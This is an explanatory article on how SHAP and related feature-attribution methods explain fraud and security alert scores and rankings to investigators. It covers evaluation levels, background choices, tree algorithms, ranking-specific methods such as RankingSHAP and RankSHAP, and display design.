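# Explaining Machine-Learning Alert Rankings to Investigators

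## What is a ranked alert, and why explain it to an investigator?

Banks, online shops and network-security teams use machine-learning models to flag card payments, bank accounts or connections between computers for human review. The model gives each item a score, and a high score means that the item resembles past fraud or attacks. A flagged item is an alert, and the fraud or security analyst who decides what to do with it is an investigator. Sorting the alerts by score produces a ranking. Investigators seldom have time for every alert, so the ranking largely determines which ones they open.

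A score alone gives an investigator nothing to follow up, so many systems add a short list of reasons, such as "new device" or "shipping address far from billing address". The usual tool is SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features, the individual pieces of information that went into it. Researchers have to test separately whether such a list describes the model accurately and whether it helps the person who reads it.

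### One payment, from score to decision

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online merchant reviews payments. The merchant scores every payment from 0 to 1000 with a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of a set of decision trees. The system approves payments that score under 500, 82.1% of the total, without human involvement, and rejects the 3.2% that score over 617. Payments in the review band, from 500 to 617, go to a fraud analyst. The merchant also has rules of thumb that send some payments to review whatever their score.

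Suppose a payment scores 560. The analyst opens it and sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the browser and device, the location the IP address suggests, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can then approve, reject or escalate the payment. Approving it brings in revenue if the customer is honest. Rejecting it either stops a fraud or turns away a good customer. Escalating it passes the case to a senior analyst, who does more research or contacts the customer. The senior analyst is much more likely to get the answer right, but takes much longer.

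The merchant learns whether a payment was fraudulent only after the analyst's decision, and is more likely to discover a wrong approval than a wrong rejection. If the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the real cardholder disputes the charge and the merchant discovers the mistake. If the analyst rejects an honest customer's payment, the customer may try another card or another shop, and the merchant may never hear of the error.

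Unlike card fraud, money laundering has no cardholder to dispute a transaction. A bank's investigator looks at an account or a chain of transfers and decides whether to report it to the authorities, and the bank often never finds out whether the money was criminal. The outcomes used to train a model are therefore mostly earlier investigators' opinions, so the model learns to predict which cases investigators report rather than which cases involve laundering.

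In network security, the first task is triage, which *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) defines as deciding whether an alert is justified or false. Junior analysts usually do this and pass serious cases to more experienced colleagues. They can often settle a case by retrieving more logs, but if they wrongly close an alert about a well-hidden intruder, the mistake may never be discovered. Alerts that nobody opens are never judged justified or false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of unopened alerts as one measure of an overloaded team.

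Uetz and colleagues also argue for a ranked queue instead of a fixed threshold, because a threshold set by hand usually lets through too many alerts or too few, while analysts with a queue can start at the top and stop when their time runs out. Their own scores come from expert rules, not machine learning, but the queue works the same way. The choice affects what an explanation has to cover. An analyst working in a review band wants to know why this payment scored 560, but for one working through a queue, it may matter more why one alert ranks above another.

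### Counting the errors

Amarasinghe and colleagues report that about 15% of the payments in the merchant's review band are fraudulent. The share of true cases in a set is called its base rate. An analyst who approved every payment without reading it would be about 85% accurate but would catch no fraud, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate. The professional analysts in the study were between 77% and 83% accurate, which is less accurate than approving everything.

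Now suppose a more careful analyst rejects 16 of the 100 payments. The 6 frauds among them are true positives, and the 10 honest payments are false positives. Among the payments the analyst approves, the 9 frauds are false negatives and the 75 honest payments are true negatives.

| Measure | What it divides | Approve all 100 | Reject 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions by all alerts | 85% | 81% |
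| Recall (true positive rate) | rejected frauds by all frauds | 0 of 15, or 0% | 6 of 15, or 40% |
| False positive rate | rejected honest payments by all honest payments | 0 of 85, or 0% | 10 of 85, or 12% |
| Precision | rejected frauds by all rejections | undefined | 6 of 16, or 38% |

The careful analyst is less accurate than a policy of approving everything, but saves the merchant money. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and risks attracting more fraud. They put the cost of blocking an honest payment at 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the payment. If every payment is for $100, approving everything costs 15 × $300, or $4,500, while the careful analyst's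 errors cost 9 × $300 plus 10 × $80, or $3,500. The researchers divide the loss by what perfect decisions would have earned (here $34,000, counting the customers' future business) and call the result percent dollar regret. It is about 13% for approving everything and 10% for the careful analyst.

An earlier experiment with the same merchant, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used the simpler measures of accuracy, recall and the false positive rate. The researchers chose these because they knew the number of alerts, frauds and honest payments in a sample before the experiment started, so they could work out how many cases they needed. Precision depends on how many payments the analysts reject, which isn't known in advance. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so approving every payment would be only 50% accurate. This made accuracy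 easier to interpret, but the analysts saw a different mix of cases from the one they expect at work.

"False positive" has two meanings, which causes trouble when people compare studies. Security teams often apply the term to the alert itself, so all 85 honest payments would be false positives before an analyst reviews them. The table applies it to the analyst's verdicts instead.

Base rates in security can be far lower than 15%. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a filter that kept every real alert and wrongly kept just 1% of the harmless ones would still give analysts about 100 false alerts for each real one. Overlooking this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy, and it explains how a team can buy a very accurate detector and still be overwhelmed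 by false alerts.

### What the explanation is for

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that automated decisions need explanation when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, so that a system can do well on its stated objective and still fail at what people want from it. They give postal-code sorting as a case that needs no explanation. Fraud review does need it, because the model predicts a label, while the merchant also wants to keep good customers, treat them fairly and catch tricks that don't appear in past cases.

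An explanation can serve four purposes within a review team. The most obvious is to help the analyst reach a decision. Jesus and colleagues expect explanations to speed analysts up by pointing them to the information that weighs most in the model. A second, related purpose is to direct the search for evidence. The analyst treats "new device" as a lead, checks the login history, and decides the case based on what is there. A lead can be worth following even when the score is wrong.

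An explanation also helps justify the file later, when an auditor asks why the system flagged a payment. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, as close to a default choice for this because it gives regulators a consistent account of each flag. But TreeSHAP explains the model's score, and the analyst may have rejected the payment for a different reason, which the file should also record.

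The remaining purpose of an explanation is to help find faults in the model. The reader is then more likely to be a data scientist than an investigator, and will look for patterns across many alerts instead of the reasons for a single one. A list of reasons that makes no sense may be especially useful to this reader because it can point to a fault, even though it is a nuisance to an analyst with a queue to clear.

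At the end of 2026, legal duties to explain mostly concern people other than the investigator. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" as one way of assessing a model's design, but the accompanying bulletin from the national-bank regulator, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), confirms that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. This right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The rules for those systems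 apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). The list includes credit scoring but, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give further examples of what counts as high-risk. Neither the American guidance nor Article 86 requires a bank to show its investigators why an alert scored highly.

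### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

If a script submitted many of the frauds in the training data exactly on the minute, the model that scored the payment at 560 might have learned to add risk to any payment whose timestamp ends in zero seconds. A list headed by "seconds: 00" would then be faithful, but most analysts would take it for a software bug. A list headed by "new device" and "unusual shipping address" would be plausible but unfaithful if those features barely moved the score. An analyst who read it would have a sensible theory of the payment and a false belief about the model. Jacovi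 and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on it, such as when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Asking investigators whether an explanation looks right cannot establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. A weaker form of this effect could appear wherever explanations happen to look better on the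 cases that the model gets right.

They also ask researchers to judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of case, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, and a determined critic will always find a counter-example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts their definitions, along with the view that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) ties plausibility to one particular use of explanation, which is to justify and persuade. It calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because a system that aims to persuade may work against a user who is trying to check it.

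### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by how close they come to real use. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, rather than people, to assess quality. For example, researchers might delete the features listed in an explanation and measure how far the score falls. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but someone must first show that the formula tracks something people care about.

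Human-grounded evaluation puts people, often without special training, on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change to get a different output. Volunteers are much easier to find than fraud analysts, but their results may not carry over to real tasks. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to earlier research in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether the same explanations helped people with a real task.

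In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task on real data. It is slow and expensive, but it is the only level of evaluation that directly measures whether investigators decide better. A sound design includes a score-only condition, in which people see the case and the score but no reasons. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment that lacked this condition. Five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen, with and without a model that came with SHAP explanations. They did better with the system, but no group saw the model's prediction alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) includes cases without explanations to check whether the explanations raise analysts' trust without improving their decisions.

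## How does SHAP turn a score, or a rank, into a list of reasons?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members, according to how much each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine-learning models and called the result SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between an alert's score and the average score of some comparison cases, and divides it among the alert's features. The features with the largest shares become the investigator's list of reasons. Changing the comparison cases can change the top reason, even if the model and the alert stay the same.

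### The Shapley formula

To measure how much a feature adds, the software must score the alert without it. Most models cannot accept a blank field, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases, which form the background distribution. The value function, v(S), is the average score when the features in a set S keep the alert's values and the rest take background values. It equals the average background score when S is empty and the alert's actual score when S contains every feature.

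The Shapley share of feature i, written φᵢ, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, d is the total number of features, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The right-hand bracket is the change in the average score when i joins S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all possible orders in which the members of S come first and i comes next. If the alert's features are revealed one at a time, the formula therefore gives the average change in the score when i appears, taken over every possible order.

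Suppose a model uses three yes-or-no features: a high amount (A), a new device (N) and a new country (C). Each equals 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model computes:

Score = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.15N + 0.40NC

The last term counts only when the device and the country are both new. An alert with all three features scores 0.70. The background is an ordinary payment with none of them, which scores 0.05. SHAP divides the difference of 0.65 among the three features, which can be added in six orders.

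| Order of appearance | High amount adds | New device adds | New country adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| A, C, N | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 |
| N, A, C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| N, C, A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| C, A, N | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 |
| C, N, A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **0.10** | **0.35** | **0.20** |

The new device adds 0.15 if it comes before the new country, but 0.55 if it comes after, because it then also triggers the joint term. The new country adds 0.40 if the new device is already there and nothing otherwise. An investigator would see "new device" first on the list, then "new country" and "high amount".

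Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the gap between the alert's score and the background average (0.10 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.65). Symmetry means that two features get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect. This is why the joint term of 0.40 splits into 0.20 for the device and 0.20 for the country. The dummy axiom means that a feature that never changes v gets nothing. The fourth axiom requires that the shares for a sum of two models equal the sum of their shares. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from slightly different properties. One is consistency, which means that a feature's share cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of the others.

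A feature's share can differ from the amount by which the score would fall without that feature. Suppose an analyst reads "new device: +0.35" and then learns that the device is the customer's old laptop. The score would drop to 0.15, not to 0.35 as the analyst might expect, because the joint term disappears too. Ruling out the new country would take 0.40 off the score, although its share is only 0.20. The shares divide credit fairly in Shapley's sense, but they are a poor guide to how the score will change when an investigator finds that one of the reasons is mistaken.

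One remedy is to report the joint effect separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines SHAP interaction values for pairs of features. In the example, the values are 0.10 for the high amount, 0.15 for the new device alone, 0 for the new country alone, and 0.40 for the device and country together, which matches the model's formula exactly. The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 1,225 in a model with 50 features.

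The shares also depend on the scale of the score. Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and software often explains that number instead of the probability the analyst sees. If the example's scores are probabilities, the log-odds shares are about 2.09 for the new device, 0.86 for the new country and 0.84 for the high amount. The high amount's share is nearly equal to the new country's on this scale, but only half as large on the probability scale.

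### The same alert against a different background

Now suppose half the background cases have a new device, perhaps because many customers have just replaced their phones. None has a high amount or a new country. The average background score rises to 0.125, which leaves 0.575 to divide.

The high amount still gets 0.10. Because half the background devices are new, revealing the alert's new device adds only 0.075 if it comes before the new country and 0.275 if it comes after, an average of 0.175. Revealing the country now adds 0.20 even when it comes first, because it triggers the joint term with the background devices that are new. It adds 0.40 when it comes after the device, so its average is 0.30. "New country" has replaced "new device" as the top reason, although the model and the alert are unchanged.

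Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, found the same kind of effect with real card payments. They trained several models on 24 features from a public fraud dataset and explained one transaction twice, first with only normal transactions as the background and then with only frauds. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for simple models such as logistic regression, but changed more for random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, which fraud teams are more likely to use. One transaction cannot show how often this happens, but the toy example shows why it can happen. If the alert were compared with a past fraud that also had a high amount, a new device and a new country, its shares would all be zero.

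Psychoula and colleagues note that image-processing researchers often use a black picture as the reference, but fraud detection has no obvious equivalent. Setting every field to zero would describe a suspicious account, because an account age of zero days means the account is brand new. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the study of analysts that included cases without explanations, compares eight ways of filling in absent features, most of which belong to one of four families.

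| Background | Where the values of absent features come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One chosen case, such as all zeros or the average customer | The shares depend heavily on the case chosen |
| Marginal | Past cases drawn without regard to the alert | Some of the combinations could never occur |
| Conditional | Past cases that resemble the alert in the features already revealed | Close matches are scarce, so the software has to estimate |
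| Counterfactual | Versions of the alert changed enough to get a different result | The shares depend on which changes the search finds |

A counterfactual search gives all the credit to the change it settles on, even when a different change would also be enough. In the example, suppose any score under 0.50 avoids review. Making only the country familiar lowers the score to 0.30, and making only the device familiar lowers it to 0.15. Either change is enough, so either the country or the device could get all the credit.

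In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions like these. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. A review team that keeps explanations for auditors would also need to record the background, since nobody can reproduce the shares without it.

### True to the model or true to the data?

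The longest-running dispute is over whether to use a marginal or a conditional background, which some papers call interventional and observational. The two give the same shares when features are independent, but many features in payment data are correlated.

Suppose each alert also records whether the browser's time zone is unfamiliar (Z). The model doesn't use this field, but in past data the time zone is unfamiliar exactly when the country is new. Suppose too that all these features are so rare in the background that their averages are practically zero. With a marginal background, Z gets a share of zero, because changing it never changes the score. With a conditional background, an unfamiliar time zone implies that the country is new, so revealing it raises the expected score just as revealing the country would. The shares become 0.10 for the high amount, 0.42 for the new device, and 0.07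 each for the country and the time zone, so an investigator would see the time zone listed as a reason even though the model doesn't use it.

This does not break Shapley's dummy axiom, which requires zero credit only for a feature that never changes v. With a conditional background, the time zone does change v. Critics of conditional backgrounds therefore want a stricter rule that gives zero credit to any feature the model's output never depends on.

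Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use health records to demonstrate the problem in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index a share because it is correlated with the features in the model, while marginal SHAP values gave it none.

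The case against marginal backgrounds is that they can combine values that don't belong together, such as a two-day-old account and the purchase history of a ten-year customer. The model has never seen such an account, so its score for one may be arbitrary, but that score still goes into the average. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) describes how one group of researchers defended marginal backgrounds on causal grounds, while another replied that ignoring correlations makes explanations unintelligible when there are many features.

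Chen and colleagues argue that each choice suits a different purpose, and test this with two datasets. For loans, they trained a logistic regression model to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set them to their averages one by one, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal share of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test produces.

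Their other dataset contained gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then looked for those genes in a trained model's explanations. They found more of them with conditional values, because the model often used only one gene from a correlated group. But they did about as well with marginal values after training a different linear model that spreads its weight across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

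Chen and colleagues prefer explanations that are true to the model in most applications. This is clearly right for an audit file, where a note that the system flagged a payment because of its time zone would be false if the system never used the time zone. The choice is less obvious when an analyst only wants a lead, since an unfamiliar time zone may be worth checking whether or not the model used it. Conditional values can also reveal that a model relies on a proxy for a characteristic the bank has excluded, such as nationality, although Chen and colleagues point out that simply checking correlations can do this too. Investigators need to know which kind of list they are reading, because a reason such as "new device" looks the same in both.

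### How software computes the values

Three features give eight sets to score, but the 54 features in the fraud dataset that *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* uses give 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion, and each set's score must be averaged over the background. In practice, software avoids scoring every set by estimating the shares or using the structure of the model.

**KernelSHAP** works with any model. It draws a sample of feature sets, finds v for each, and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v from which features are present. The coefficients are the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved that this gives the exact Shapley values if the regression includes every set and each set has the weight:

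(d − 1) ÷ [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they come closest to isolating a single feature. With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the shares to add up correctly. Using only a sample of sets introduces some random error, so two runs on the same alert can order reasons with similar shares differently.

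KernelSHAP usually simplifies the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which gives marginal shares. SHAP can also be slow when used as a general-purpose method. Psychoula and colleagues used it this way to explain one transaction scored by gradient-boosted trees, which took 120 seconds with 600 background cases and 242 seconds with 4,000.

**TreeSHAP** is fast because it uses the structure of decision trees, which send each case left or right at a series of splits until it reaches a final score. Lundberg, Erion and Lee start with a simple way to find v for one set of known features. At a split on a known feature, the method follows the branch that the alert takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training cases that went each way. TreeSHAP does this for all the sets at once. As it moves down the tree, it tracks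 what proportion of the sets would reach each branch, counted separately by set size because Shapley's weights depend on size. Each feature's shares from the individual trees then add up to its share for the whole model. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report that explaining a prediction by 1,000 trees with 100 features takes 0.08 seconds.

TreeSHAP is exact in that it has no sampling error, but its results still depend on the choice of background. The training-case counts inside the trees act as a background, but they only approximate a conditional one. A feature that appears in none of the trees gets no credit, unlike the time zone in the example. The version in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses these counts by default and offers an option that treats features as independent. Two teams could therefore run TreeSHAP on the same alert and model and get different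 lists of reasons.

**Trained approximators** do most of their computation before any alert arrives. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* trains a neural network to take in a case and output all its SHAP values together. Training reduces the same weighted error that KernelSHAP minimises, averaged over many cases. A new alert then needs only one pass through the network, which takes milliseconds and so suits systems that score payments as they happen.

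The network can be wrong about individual alerts, and its errors depend on the background. The study compares the approximator's top feature with the one from a long KernelSHAP run. They agree in 80% of cases for marginal values, but only 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual values. The study describes the approximators as highly accurate overall, but an investigator who sees a conditional list from such a system would have the wrong top reason about a third of the time, even if we accept the conditional definition.

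### How LIME and TreeInterpreter differ

LIME also changes the alert's features, scores the altered versions and fits a linear model to the results. It gives more weight to versions that resemble the original, and it can penalise long explanations so that fewer features appear. Lundberg and Lee show that KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular set of weights and no penalty. LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, so its coefficients need not add up to the score and can violate the consistency property.

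LIME was much quicker in the tests by Psychoula and colleagues, taking about five seconds for the gradient-boosted trees. But on a dataset with many categorical features, such as card type and email domain, they found large gaps between the model's prediction and the prediction implied by LIME's explanation. They considered SHAP with 600 background cases one of the best compromises, although it ran about as fast as LIME only on the simpler models.

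TreeInterpreter is a program that explains tree models using a method by a developer named Saabas. It follows the alert down each tree and records the average training score at every split. If the average rises from 20 to 40 when the alert takes the "new device" branch, the method credits the new device with 20 points. The calculation is simple, and the contributions plus the starting average add up to the alert's score, but the method considers features only in the order in which the tree splits on them.

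Lundberg, Erion and Lee illustrate a flaw in the Saabas method with a made-up model that predicts the risk of a disease from fever and cough. The risk is 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common in the training data. The tree splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms the Saabas method attributes 20 to fever and 40 to cough, while SHAP attributes 30 to each. They then add 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. The new tree splits on cough first, and the Saabas value for cough drops from 40 to 25, even though cough now matters more. The SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. A TreeInterpreter list of reasons for an alert therefore partly reflects the order of the splits, which is irrelevant to an analyst.

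### From a score to a rank

All these methods explain a score, but an analyst with a ranked queue may want to know why the alert scoring 0.70 ranks above one scoring 0.30. Suppose the lower alert also has a high amount and a new device, but comes from a familiar country. Its shares against the all-zero background are 0.10 for the amount, 0.15 for the device and zero for the country.

Subtracting the lower alert's shares from the higher alert's leaves 0 for the amount, 0.20 for the device and 0.20 for the country. These differences add up to the gap of 0.40, but the new device accounts for half of it, even though both alerts have one. The analyst might reasonably wonder how the device can explain why one alert ranks above the other.

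This happens because each set of shares compares an alert with an ordinary payment. A new country raises the score only if the device is new as well, so Shapley's rule gives the device part of the credit. The shares are a sensible explanation of how both alerts differ from ordinary payments, but not of how the two alerts differ from each other.

A method designed for pairs doesn't necessarily avoid this. Hu and colleagues explain a preference between two items by hiding the same features in both and measuring how the preference changes. They mainly target preferences that no single score can represent, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. An alert queue sorted by score never contains such a loop, and the preference between two alerts is the difference between their scores. If the software uses the all-zero background, hiding features in both alerts gives the same result as subtracting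 one alert's SHAP values from the other's, which is 0.20 for the device and 0.20 for the country.

The background has to change instead. If the lower alert is the background, SHAP replaces an absent device or amount with that alert's value, so the device is still new and the amount is still high. Only the country differs, and it gets the full 0.40. A whole queue can also serve as the background. Suppose every alert waiting for review has a new device, half have a high amount and a fifth have a new country. The table shows each feature's share for the 0.70 alert under each comparison.

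| Compared with | Background average | High amount | New device | New country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary payment | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Payments of which half have a new device | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Other alerts in the queue | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.32 |
| The 0.30 alert | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

When queued alerts are the background, "new device" drops off the list of reasons because every alert in the queue has one, even though it is part of the case for rejecting the payment. Analysts need that reason when deciding whether to block the customer, though not when choosing which alert to open. The queue also changes through the day, so the same payment could have different reasons at nine o'clock and at noon, which would be awkward to explain to an auditor.

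*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* includes a variant close to this, whose background contains only cases with scores in a chosen range. A merchant could set that range to its review band. The variant produced the most concentrated lists of the eight, but analysts tended to find them confusing.

### Methods built for rankings

Even with a suitable background, a feature's share of the score doesn't show how many places the feature moved the alert. Without its high amount, the 0.70 alert would score 0.60. If twelve other alerts score between 0.60 and 0.70, it would fall twelve places, but if none do, it would stay where it was. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing the quantity that Shapley's rule divides. It can explain an item's rank, or whether the item makes the top few, as well as its score. The method works on tables of data and is aimed at rankings in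 hiring, college admissions and lending. Of the ranking methods here, it comes closest to what a fraud team would need, since a team with time for 50 alerts wants to know why a particular one made the top 50.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) explains the order of a whole list. It hides a feature by giving every item the same background value for that feature, ranks the items again and measures how much the order has changed. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for an unchanged order and −1 for a reversed one. Other measures can focus on the top of the list or on the position of a single item. Shapley's rule then divides the result among the features.

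Heuss and colleagues tested the idea on a made-up model for ranking job applicants. The model usually cuts an applicant's score by 90% for failing to meet the minimum requirements, so the requirements are normally the most important feature. In one test, all the applicants met them. Ordinary SHAP still ranked the requirements as the most important feature, because meeting them gave each applicant a high score. RankingSHAP gave the requirements a value close to zero, because hiding that feature for every applicant left the order almost unchanged.

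This would not solve the problem for the two example alerts. With an all-zero background, hiding the new device in both alerts removes the effect of the new country and leaves them tied. If a tie counts as a change of order, RankingSHAP also splits the credit equally between the device and the country. Comparing whole lists removes a shared feature from the explanation when it raises or scales every score equally, but not when another feature's effect depends on it. The explanation still depends on the choice of background.

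The team also ran RankingSHAP on two web-search datasets, with 46 and 136 features. It placed the three most important features an average of 0.1 places off in one dataset and 0.7 in the other. Averaging ordinary SHAP values over the top five documents put them 2.7 and 24.1 places off. The comparison favours RankingSHAP because the correct answers came from a longer calculation of the same quantity that it estimates. The results show that RankingSHAP approximates its own definition well and that ordinary SHAP measures something else, but they don't show whether RankingSHAP's definition suits the reader.

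*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) measures how good a ranking is with NDCG, a standard measure for search engines that adds up the relevance of the results, giving less weight to those further down. It then applies Shapley's rule to the NDCG the ranking model achieves when it can use only some of the features.

Chowdhury and colleagues also claim that RankingSHAP breaks the Shapley axioms, while Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits them. Much of the disagreement arises because Chowdhury and colleagues restate RankingSHAP as a regression that compares two orderings directly. The algorithm that Heuss and colleagues describe first converts each new ordering to a single number, and Shapley shares of any such number satisfy the axioms automatically. The two groups still differ over whether to explain similarity to the model's original order or the quality of the ranking.

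The RankSHAP tests used text search, with words as the features. The researchers took 250 queries from each of two collections, MS MARCO and Robust04, and tried to rebuild the model's order from each method's word scores. With the language model BERT ranking ten MS MARCO documents, Kendall's tau between the rebuilt and original orders was 0.59 for RankSHAP and 0.45 for RankingSHAP. With 100 documents, these fell to 0.39 and 0.28. An analyst's queue could easily hold 100 alerts, and a tau of 0.39 means that about 30% of pairs are in the wrong order.

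Thirty people also used the explanations to try to put five short passages in the model's order. Their average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP and 0.52 with RankingSHAP. Random word scores still gave 0.23, because participants could read the passages and guess.

Neither team tested its method on fraud or security alerts, and RankSHAP would be hard to transfer to them. It requires a relevance label for each item, which for alerts would mean a record of which ones are real, and a bank doesn't have that when it ranks the queue. When labels are missing, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest using the ranking model's own scores or inferring relevance from behaviour such as clicks, though they warn that this can carry over biases from the records. In a money-laundering team, the nearest equivalent to clicks would be earlier investigators' verdicts, so the standard for a good ranking would come from the same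 opinions the model was trained on.

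## How are the reasons shown to investigators?

SHAP gives every feature a signed number, so a fraud model with 54 features has 54 numbers for each alert. Software usually shows the investigator only three to ten of them, sorted and coloured, with the features renamed. This display can mislead the investigator even when every number is correct.

### From 54 numbers to four bars

The screen in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, for example, shows the model's score between 0 and 1, its percentile, and a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative. It also shows short sentences that software generates from those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could check the reasons against the raw data, which came with the spread of each number and the past risk for each category. The fraud analysts who worked with Amarasinghe and colleagues saw a plainer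 format, with feature names paired with importance scores.

Showing only four features hides the small contributions, which can add up. Suppose an alert's four largest shares are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, and the other 50 features add 0.007 each. The four bars account for 0.29 of the score, and the hidden features account for 0.35. One extra bar for "everything else" would show their total. A list limited to positive shares also leaves out anything that counts in the customer's favour, such as a ten-year-old account.

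Sorting reasons by size can suggest a firmer order than the calculation supports. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) recalculates SHAP values for housing data under every background distribution consistent with a small sample. With a sample of 0.4% of the data, income and closeness to the ocean were always the top two features, but either could come first. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a test for tree models that certifies an order only if each feature stays ahead of the next across the plausible range of the model's values. If the test doesn't certify their order, a screen could list "new device" and "new country" as joint first, but the paper leaves a detailed study of such rankings to later work.

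*FINCH* (2025) points out that separate bars also hide interactions. In the earlier three-feature example, the bars would not show that 0.40 of the score depends on the device and the country both being new.

The software must then turn column names into ordinary language. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked on this problem with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The model had one column for a child's age and several yes-or-no columns for age bands, so an age band could contribute a lot while age contributed nothing. The researchers merged such columns and added up their contributions. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

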